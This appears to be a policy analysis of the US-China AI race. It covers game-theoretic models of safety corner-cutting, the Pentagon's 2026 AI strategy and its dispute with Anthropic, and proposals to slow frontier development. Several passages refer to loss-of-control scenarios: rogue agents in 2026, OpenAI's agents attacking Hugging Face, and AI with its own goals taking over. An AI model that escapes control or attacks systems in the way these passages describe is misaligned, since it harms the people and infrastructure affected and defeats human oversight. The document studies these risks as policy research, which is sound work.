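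The near-silence on loss of control has different causes. It seems to have depended on both the lack of a precedent and the fact that no president had assigned anyone to work on the problem. Biden assigned that work in 2024, and tests for autonomy appeared in a security document. After the rogue agents set a precedent in 2026, a similar concern appeared in the accord. Two cases are very little evidence, and even the accord deals with break-ins like those that had already happened, rather than with a system that people could never bring back under control.

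These causes also reinforce one another. When a strong Chinese model appears, politicians can cite it in their warnings, companies can cite it in their requests, and agencies that study China have more to report. Loss of control, by contrast, stays neglected because no agency is assigned to study the risk without an estimate of it, and nobody in government collects the data for an estimate until an agency has that assignment. The testing centre lost its work on autonomy in 2025, and with it a chance to measure the hazard before the incidents of 2026.

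The evidence is weakest on whether officials are describing a real rivalry or have a biased view of it. As long as Chinese models stay close to American ones, careful and prejudiced officials will both write that China is close. Some forecasters expect the gap to widen to nine months in 2027. If it does, officials who are mainly describing the facts should sound calmer and be more willing to give up some of the lead for safety. If officials write just as urgently about a rival that is falling behind, habit and politics will look like the better explanations.

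## How a race could raise the danger

Even if officials have good reasons to describe AI as a race, racing could make a catastrophe more likely because competitors who fear losing may skip precautions. Researchers have examined this argument with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that several later ones extend. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

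c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

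The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and enmity e = 1. Both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither gains by cutting safety further. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of the rival is worth s × e, or 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, so it also loses 0.005. If enmity falls to 0.5, the gain and the loss balance at complete safety instead, and the risk disappears.

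Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

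These percentages follow from invented inputs and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team in that position has a fair chance of winning while being careful, so it has something to lose by taking risks. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it will probably lose if it is careful. When every team knows all the capabilities, close races are the dangerous ones, because the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

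Extra teams usually add to the danger. In the second row of the table, increasing the number of ignorant teams from two to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore leave much of the danger if several American companies kept racing one another.

### Luck, gaps and frustrated laggards

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in capability minus safety:

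chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10 and 99 per cent when it is 50. When m is low, a state has less reason to cut corners because doing so improves its chance of winning only a little. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

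Luck also changes how information affects the risk. It is still at least as safe for states to know no one's capabilities as to know only their own. But in the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, making both states' capabilities public reduces the risk when m is below about 6 and increases it when m is higher. States compete less if they learn that the gap between them is wide, but may race harder if they learn that it is narrow. The second effect is larger only when small leads matter a great deal.

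Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans and British knew much better what a bomb would require. The United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but fear of Germany was also growing in those years, so the case can't isolate the effect of decisiveness.

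Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, looked more closely at the states' relative knowledge, the trade-off between safety and performance, and enmity. In each period of their model, two states each choose to use the most powerful version of a technology they can build, use a weaker version they understand better, or wait. Both learn over time, and the one behind may catch up.

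Greater hostility between the rivals never makes this race safer. The effect of a gap in capability depends on the side that is behind. If that side is weak or only moderately hostile, it holds back, and the danger rises when it catches up. A hostile and fairly capable rival takes risks with technology it barely understands while it is behind, so the danger falls when it catches up.

Making AI safer can even make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but both use it throughout the race if that risk is below about 17 per cent. Cutting the risk of each use from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk.

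These results complicate proposals such as McGuire's to widen the American lead to 18 months or more. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a large and visible lead is freer to be careful. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the same lead might push China to take more risks, because it is behind but clearly capable. We can't tell from theory alone which effect would be larger.

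### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this description is accurate.

In their model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI. The first to build it gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

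(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a careful rival. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 24. A country's average payoffs are then:

| Choices | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

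With the lower cost, a country does best to accelerate whatever its rival does. With the higher cost, it does best to be careful if its rival is careful and to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Game theorists call the second case a coordination game. Either mutual care or a race is stable once both countries expect it.

Even at the higher cost, a country in Abraham and colleagues' analysis gains by joining a race, because they assume, while acknowledging that they may be wrong, that a second accelerating country adds no further danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that a state can reduce the risk by pausing. If a catastrophe would be severe enough, both states pause out of self-interest, even without trusting each other. At some lower levels of severity, only the leader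 pauses, while the laggard tries to overtake it. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of opinion, but the conclusion that a state may gain by pausing alone doesn't depend on that exact number.

In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any of many rounds, and countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. If careful development brings greater benefits in those rounds, restraint is easier when AGI seems far off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses the same problem for two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patience all make slowing down more attractive, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research almost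 keeps up with the fastest possible development.

### War, loss of control and concentrated power

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a sprint to superintelligence while accepting the two main assumptions behind it, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that even so, a country that sprinted would have to survive three dangers in turn.

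The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence could end China's ability to defend itself, China might attack the data centres before the system was finished, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. Rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then they would not be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or rivals might expect to win, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. A rival that can steal the system will keep up, and one that can't has more reason to attack, so spying doesn't solve the problem. Root (2026) reaches a related result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a one-off game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging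 each other.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. A lead that large would also probably require a sudden jump in ability, perhaps because AI had begun to improve itself, which would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control.

If the engineers succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies. This third danger, concentrated power, complicates the case for racing to protect democracy from China.

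The argument is strong against a secret, all-out project to build superintelligence, like the one the USCC seemed to want in 2024. It is much weaker against the Action Plan, which is mostly about adoption and supply. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, broaden the list of dangers. They define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and describe five ways AI could cause one:

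- AI with goals of its own takes over;
- people use AI that obeys them to dominate everyone else;
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- one disruption after another weakens society until it collapses;
- people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose power.

They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the rest. If five such dangers were independent and each had a 3 per cent chance, to take an invented figure, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent. But this counts against racing only to the extent that racing makes them more likely. People could gradually hand over decisions to AI, for example, even without any rivalry.

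Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote this paper, so it is not independent support for their earlier one. The United States could speed up the race, provoke a rival that doesn't yet seem determined to build superintelligence, and then be overtaken. On war, Rendall and colleagues fear that military AI will leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that a weaker nuclear power might let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating those decisions. They also describe how secret cyberattacks could lead two countries into a war that each expected to win.

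The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues against speed in his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. According to the editors' summary, he argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will grow from flawed products to catastrophic security failures as AI improves. Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long approach to AGI during which governments guess at one another's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. The editors point out that competitive pressure may make openness less likely. If it does, the race would be fast but lack the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

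### Testing the premises

In nearly all these models, safety slows development. Armstrong and colleagues build this in by subtracting safety from capability, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states it as a condition for a race to the bottom. The premise clearly holds for delaying a release to test a model, but less clearly for research on controlling AI. A company can sell a reliable system more easily than an erratic one, and the Action Plan supports such research because it would let the armed forces use AI more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge a common argument for speed, that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. A race is therefore most likely to make developers skip precautions that take time and don't improve the product.

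The winner-take-all assumption matters even more. If coming second were worth 70 instead of 20 in the example based on the RAND model, the gain from accelerating against a careful rival would fall from 24 to 9. That is less than even the lower cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. Arbel and Tokson's evidence that AI methods leak and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power are reasons to think that second place would be tolerable. These reasons make a reckless race less rational, but leaders could still start one if they believe that second place means subjugation.

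The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu also leave out any chance for rivals to watch each other's precautions and respond. In practice, CAISI can measure a published Chinese model, and satellites can reveal a large data centre, but neither shows whether a laboratory skipped its tests. The United States and China can therefore learn a fair amount about each other's capabilities but little about each other's precautions. The reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that publishing the size of a narrow gap between them is useful if the race isn't very decisive and dangerous if it is.

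Researchers disagree about how much a treaty could reveal. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. Inspectors would probably also need some access to the chips or the staff to check what a data centre was training.

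### What happens when people play out a race

Because people in a crisis don't calculate equilibria, some researchers have used war games to study how they might act in an AI race. Katzke and Futerman cite one by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries compete to build radically transformative AI. Players whose countries had fallen behind regularly went to war. The organisers reasoned that, without an earlier treaty guaranteeing their independence, such countries would see a rival's use of the technology as a threat to their existence and feel justified in attacking.

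This shows that people can find the path to war plausible when they reason as the side that is behind. It is weak evidence of how likely such a war is, because players in a war game lose nothing by starting a war, and the game's designers decide in advance how powerful the AI will be.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's series of Day After AGI exercises, in which participants meet under a simulated national security adviser and work out what an imaginary AI crisis means for the United States. This is a sensible way to find gaps in American preparations. But every scenario begins with an acute crisis for American security, so the exercises can't show whether a race makes such crises more likely. To test the effect of the race framing, organisers could brief some groups about a race and others about a shared hazard, then compare their decisions.

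### Where beliefs enter

Governments can't know the true values of the numbers in these models, so they act on estimates. Roussel and colleagues write that players decide based on their perception of reality. If people believe it, race framing raises the apparent value of coming first and lowers the apparent chance that the rival will hold back, while hazard framing raises the apparent cost of an accident. Officials who rarely discuss loss of control may in effect be using a very low c, and the RAND model becomes a prisoner's dilemma when c is low enough.

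Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the decision to build a superintelligence depends on a belief about the rival. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider just as bad. Leaders who care only about national survival will build it. If they put the Chinese chance at 5 per cent instead, they will hold back, even though the technology is the same. There is so little evidence about Beijing's intentions that a confident speech could easily distort this estimate.

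Trust works in a similar way when the game is one of coordination. Katzke and Futerman assign 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

or when q is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. That sounds encouraging, but it depends heavily on the 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to exceed 50 per cent. In the example based on the RAND model, with a cost of 40, it would have to exceed 60 per cent. A government that was 70 per cent confident in its rival would then be careful, and one whose confidence had fallen to 50 per cent would race.

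Warnings about the hazards of AI can also encourage a race. Someone who warns that superintelligence could overpower every army is also telling generals what it might do for them, which makes winning seem more valuable as well as making failure seem worse. Karl Mueller writes, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders might attack a rival's AGI project because they feared a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

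Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid and certain progress could lead states to take needless risks. Their example was excitement about language models at a time when many experts thought transformative AI was decades away, and it is much less convincing now. The warning still applies to claims that one country is about to win permanently, which would make the race seem more decisive than anyone knows it to be. But official language can raise the danger in this way only if it changes the estimates of the people in Washington or Beijing who decide how fast to build AI.

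## What race language has changed in practice

Race language can make AI more dangerous only if it changes people's decisions. This effect is hard to show because the rivalry with China would have led to some of the same decisions whatever words officials used. It is clearest where decision-makers cited the race as their reason, and where an earlier or parallel decision suggests what they would have done otherwise.

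### The Pentagon's January memo

In a six-page strategy dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race or an arms race five times, though he named no rival country. He wrote that it would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

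Hegseth did not define "alignment". If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was accepting some risk that AI would act against its operators' wishes, in projects that include software agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. But he may have been telling offices not to wait until everyone agreed. Elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another, and the disputed sentence is in a paragraph about how quickly the department learns and fields new tools.

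A model's political leanings are a third possibility, but Hegseth dealt with those separately. He ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, but none for whether a model follows its operators' intentions. In October the Pentagon gave its buyers guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

In the memo, Hegseth created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers". Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters that the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks", a term a safety engineer would usually apply to skipping a test.

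Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. This makes a company less attractive as a supplier if it asks for longer to test a model for military work. A newer model may be more reliable than the one it replaces, so fast updates are not always riskier. However, at least in the unclassified text, Hegseth ordered measurements of speed, use and effect on missions, but not of accidents.

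Without the race framing, the Pentagon would probably still have tried to buy AI faster. The Biden administration had called for "responsible speed", and Kahl and Mitre, who feared a race to the bottom, also thought the Pentagon bought too slowly. Hegseth went further by ranking speed above caution, and cited the race as his reason. This is the best-supported case of the framing changing an American decision, but the change is in written orders. The Air Force's own strategy repeated the language about removing barriers. It is much harder to find out whether anyone has fielded an unsafe system as a result, because skipped tests leave little record.

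### How much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warned that talk of an arms race was leading people to accept more risk from military AI. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. His design target was at least a thousand times stricter. Starr also thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

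Hegseth wanted three million military and civilian staff to have AI. For a group that size, Starr's upper limit would allow 300 deaths a year, and his target would allow fewer than one. These limits were not meant for soldiers, but they are examples of a numerical threshold. Hegseth compared two risks without quantifying either and applied the same comparison to office assistants and weapons, which leaves no way to tell how many accidents would be too many.

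Khlaaf and Myers West mention one of the Pentagon's own limits, MIL-STD-882, a standard that tells engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and defines acceptable risk. Because it is a department standard rather than a law, Hegseth's board could apparently waive it.

Americans developed strict safety limits for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a dangerous rival does not by itself force a country to lower its standards. The comparison makes the Cold War look a little safer than it was, because Starr's limits were for civilian power and the weapons programmes took far bigger risks. Still, it suggests that rivalry alone did not force Hegseth's decision.

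Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about who is responsible. They blame AI companies and "AI safety" organisations for replacing engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" with vaguer versions, and for using speculative existential risks, alongside the arms race, to justify faster adoption. They thus object to part of the hazard framing as well as the race framing. Their argument rests mostly on how people use words, not on an example of a system that passed a weaker test. Hegseth did redefine a safety term, but without help from a safety organisation. He said "responsible AI" would mean truthful AI, used securely and lawfully, which leaves out whether it is reliable.

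### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Under that clause, a company cannot restrict how the armed forces use its model beyond what the law already does. Anthropic's contracts had two such restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave his side of the dispute with Anthropic in a podcast covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He began scrutinising the company's contracts after taking over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. During about three months of negotiations, he presented Anthropic with scenarios, including a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for drone swarms. Michael replied that he couldn't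 predict every use for the next 20 years, and the Pentagon began insisting that companies allow all lawful uses, which Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to do.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company refused on the 26th. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He also objected to "lawful" as a standard for surveillance, because the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

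Amodei also pointed out that officials had threatened to label the company a security risk, but also to force it to supply its model as essential to security. They applied the label in March. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using them.

*When the Court Said Orwellian*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the ultimatum as the January strategy put into action. The memo did turn the demand into a general rule with a deadline, but by Michael's account the demand probably came first. Several things about the dispute also have little to do with race framing. Anthropic used that framing too. In the same statement, Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries, and said the company had given up several hundred million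 dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A race with China also doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed the option of mass surveillance at home.

Two courts have disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of it for its "arrogance" in criticising them (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported regulating AI (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear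 the case, and Morse expects it to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon won in the Washington appeals court partly by arguing that AI can be hazardous. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In January Hegseth had ranked the risk of "imperfect alignment" below the risk of delay. By September his department was citing the unpredictability of AI to exclude a supplier, though the failure it now feared was a model that did too little.

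The Pentagon would probably have wanted a model without a supplier's restrictions even if nobody had spoken of a race. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Armed forces dislike depending on a contractor's permission in peacetime too. The race framing may have made compromise harder, because Michael could answer each proposed exception by citing another Chinese weapon, but it doesn't explain the punishment well.

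### Blocking state laws

The most ambitious domestic use of the race argument has been to stop states from regulating AI. It rests on what the law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rivals. He argues that giving them up works only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, rules slow innovation a great deal, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

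Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But public benchmarks tend to make the follower look closer than it is, and some forecasters now expect the gap to widen. Against the second, he relies largely on research into environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that any rule is ruinous, but it is of little help in predicting the effects of a rule that makes a company hold back a frontier model for months. He considers the third assumption the weakest because deregulation also removes protections against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which threaten the leader as much as anyone.

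The record is mixed on whether the race framing has brought about deregulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. In December President Trump signed an order that invoked a race with adversaries. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and put some states at risk of losing federal broadband money.

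Trump's executive order could not overturn state AI laws, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California had adopted safety rules for frontier AI developers in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar law days after the order. Companies and investors were still spending heavily on the 2026 elections to try to block such rules, so they evidently did not think the order was enough.

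Even without Chinese competition, companies would have wanted one national rule, because complying with dozens of state laws is expensive. The race framing gave them a more patriotic argument, and perhaps helped win over the House and the president. It did not persuade the Senate or stop two of the largest states from regulating AI. The link between the framing and weaker regulation is therefore plausible for Trump's order but poorly supported for the country as a whole.

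### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Leading AI companies publish policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require if a system has them. Some let the company weaken these safeguards in response to competitors. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It would first confirm that a competitor had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, announce any change publicly, and keep its own protections stricter than the competitor's.

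The argument is that if anyone can already use a careless company's model to plan an attack, a second such model adds only slightly to the danger, while a company that stays careful loses customers and influence. But every company can reason this way, and together they may gradually lower their standards towards those of the least careful, much as theoretical models of racing teams predict. OpenAI's conditions slow this decline but don't prevent it.

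In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. Because the company used this race argument to explain its decision, there is good evidence linking race language to the policy change.

But these clauses mainly concern a race between companies. None of them requires the competitor to be Chinese, and for most of this period the closest competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI were each other and Google. If US officials had never spoken of a race with China, the companies would very probably have written much the same clauses. Official language may matter indirectly, by making it seem pointless to wait for government rules that would bind every developer at once.

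### How Chinese strategists reacted

Critics of race language often fear that it will persuade Beijing to join a race it was not running. The best evidence on Chinese reactions is *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. It studies all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published from 1988 to 2022 and have both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

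Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which the writers named more often than all other countries combined. They mostly saw America as ahead and wanted China to catch up, which is nearly the reverse of the American fear that China had already won. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time. Only a few writers urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

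The study warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which each country's anxiety drives the other to invest. Its evidence supports that fear but shows American rhetoric playing only a small part. Chinese military writers took little interest in AI before 2015. The Pentagon's Third Offset strategy changed that, followed by the 2016 victories of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat a world-class player of the board game Go, and two White House reports on AI later that year. The most cited of the 140 articles is about how AlphaGo works.

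AlphaGo was a civilian research project. The two White House reports came from the Obama administration, before Washington stressed American leadership so heavily. Chinese strategists nevertheless read the reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national priority, and Beijing published a rather similar plan the following July. American officials then took that plan as proof of Chinese ambition. This looks like a security dilemma, and most of it happened before race language became common in White House documents.

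There is slight evidence that race language itself has had an effect. In 2017, Wang Li of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group reported that the leading military powers believed the next arms race would be over intelligent machines, and concluded that China urgently had to catch up. He was also reacting to American research plans, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the plans. The sample also favours enthusiasts, since sceptics write fewer articles about military AI, and it ends before the Action Plan and the current contest over frontier models.

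The clearest case of American words changing a Chinese decision came later, when Beijing told developers not to buy the H20 chip after Lutnick's remark about addiction. Beijing already wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, so the remark may only have brought the order forward. It also gave offence by suggesting that China should depend on America, not by describing a race between the two countries.

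Three days after the Action Plan was released, Premier Li Qiang called for global AI rules at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. He would probably have made much the same proposal whatever the American plan was called, although the timing made it look like a reply to Washington. China holds the conference every year and had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Still, the contrast with the American plan's title surely helped Li present China as the more cooperative power.

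### Talks and partnerships

Race framing can also affect which countries the United States works with. In 2020 the Pentagon founded the AI Partnership for Defense to promote the responsible military use of AI among allies, and Mark Esper, then defence secretary, presented it as a way to counter China and Russia. The United States also dropped its boycott of the Global Partnership on AI, partly because many Americans saw it as useful against China, according to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. In both cases the rivalry increased international cooperation on AI safety, but without China, whose cooperation matters most.

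Race language did not rule out talks with China. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, three weeks after the Biden administration's memorandum, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was modest, and neither president gave up anything he is known to have wanted, but they reached it while the United States was describing AI as a contest. China had broken off separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, but it gave American weapons sales to Taiwan as the reason.

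## The case that competing makes the world safer

Some of the people who most want the United States to stay ahead of China are also among those most worried about losing control of AI. They see no contradiction, because they think a country needs a lead to be able to slow down for safety without being overtaken.

### A lead as a safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays urging the United States to beat China to AGI. He expected the danger to be greatest when AI systems took over AI research and made years of progress in months. A country only two months ahead of its rival would have to rush through that period, while a two-year lead would give it time to stop and solve safety problems and still come first.

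Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan that September. The head of Anthropic had thought a pause pointless in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling AI from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of the next AI (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet, and he thought "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, then joint limits on the pace of development in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

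Amodei had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of AI companies, as had OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked only for government help in developing the tools for a slowdown, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thought democracies could slow AI development, but for no longer than the American lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed for longer, he thought, those projects could pull ahead. They might then lose control of their AI, or keep control and dominate democracies militarily.

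In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a general pause and outlined a law for frontier developers. One rule would require a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

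### How many waits a lead can pay for

Suppose that Chinese developers never slow down, and that each wait sets American developers back by its full length. Dividing the lead by the length of the wait gives the number of waits they can afford. With 30 days to a month, the whole numbers are:

| American lead | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 months | 8 | 2 | 1 |
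| 8 months | 17 | 4 | 2 |

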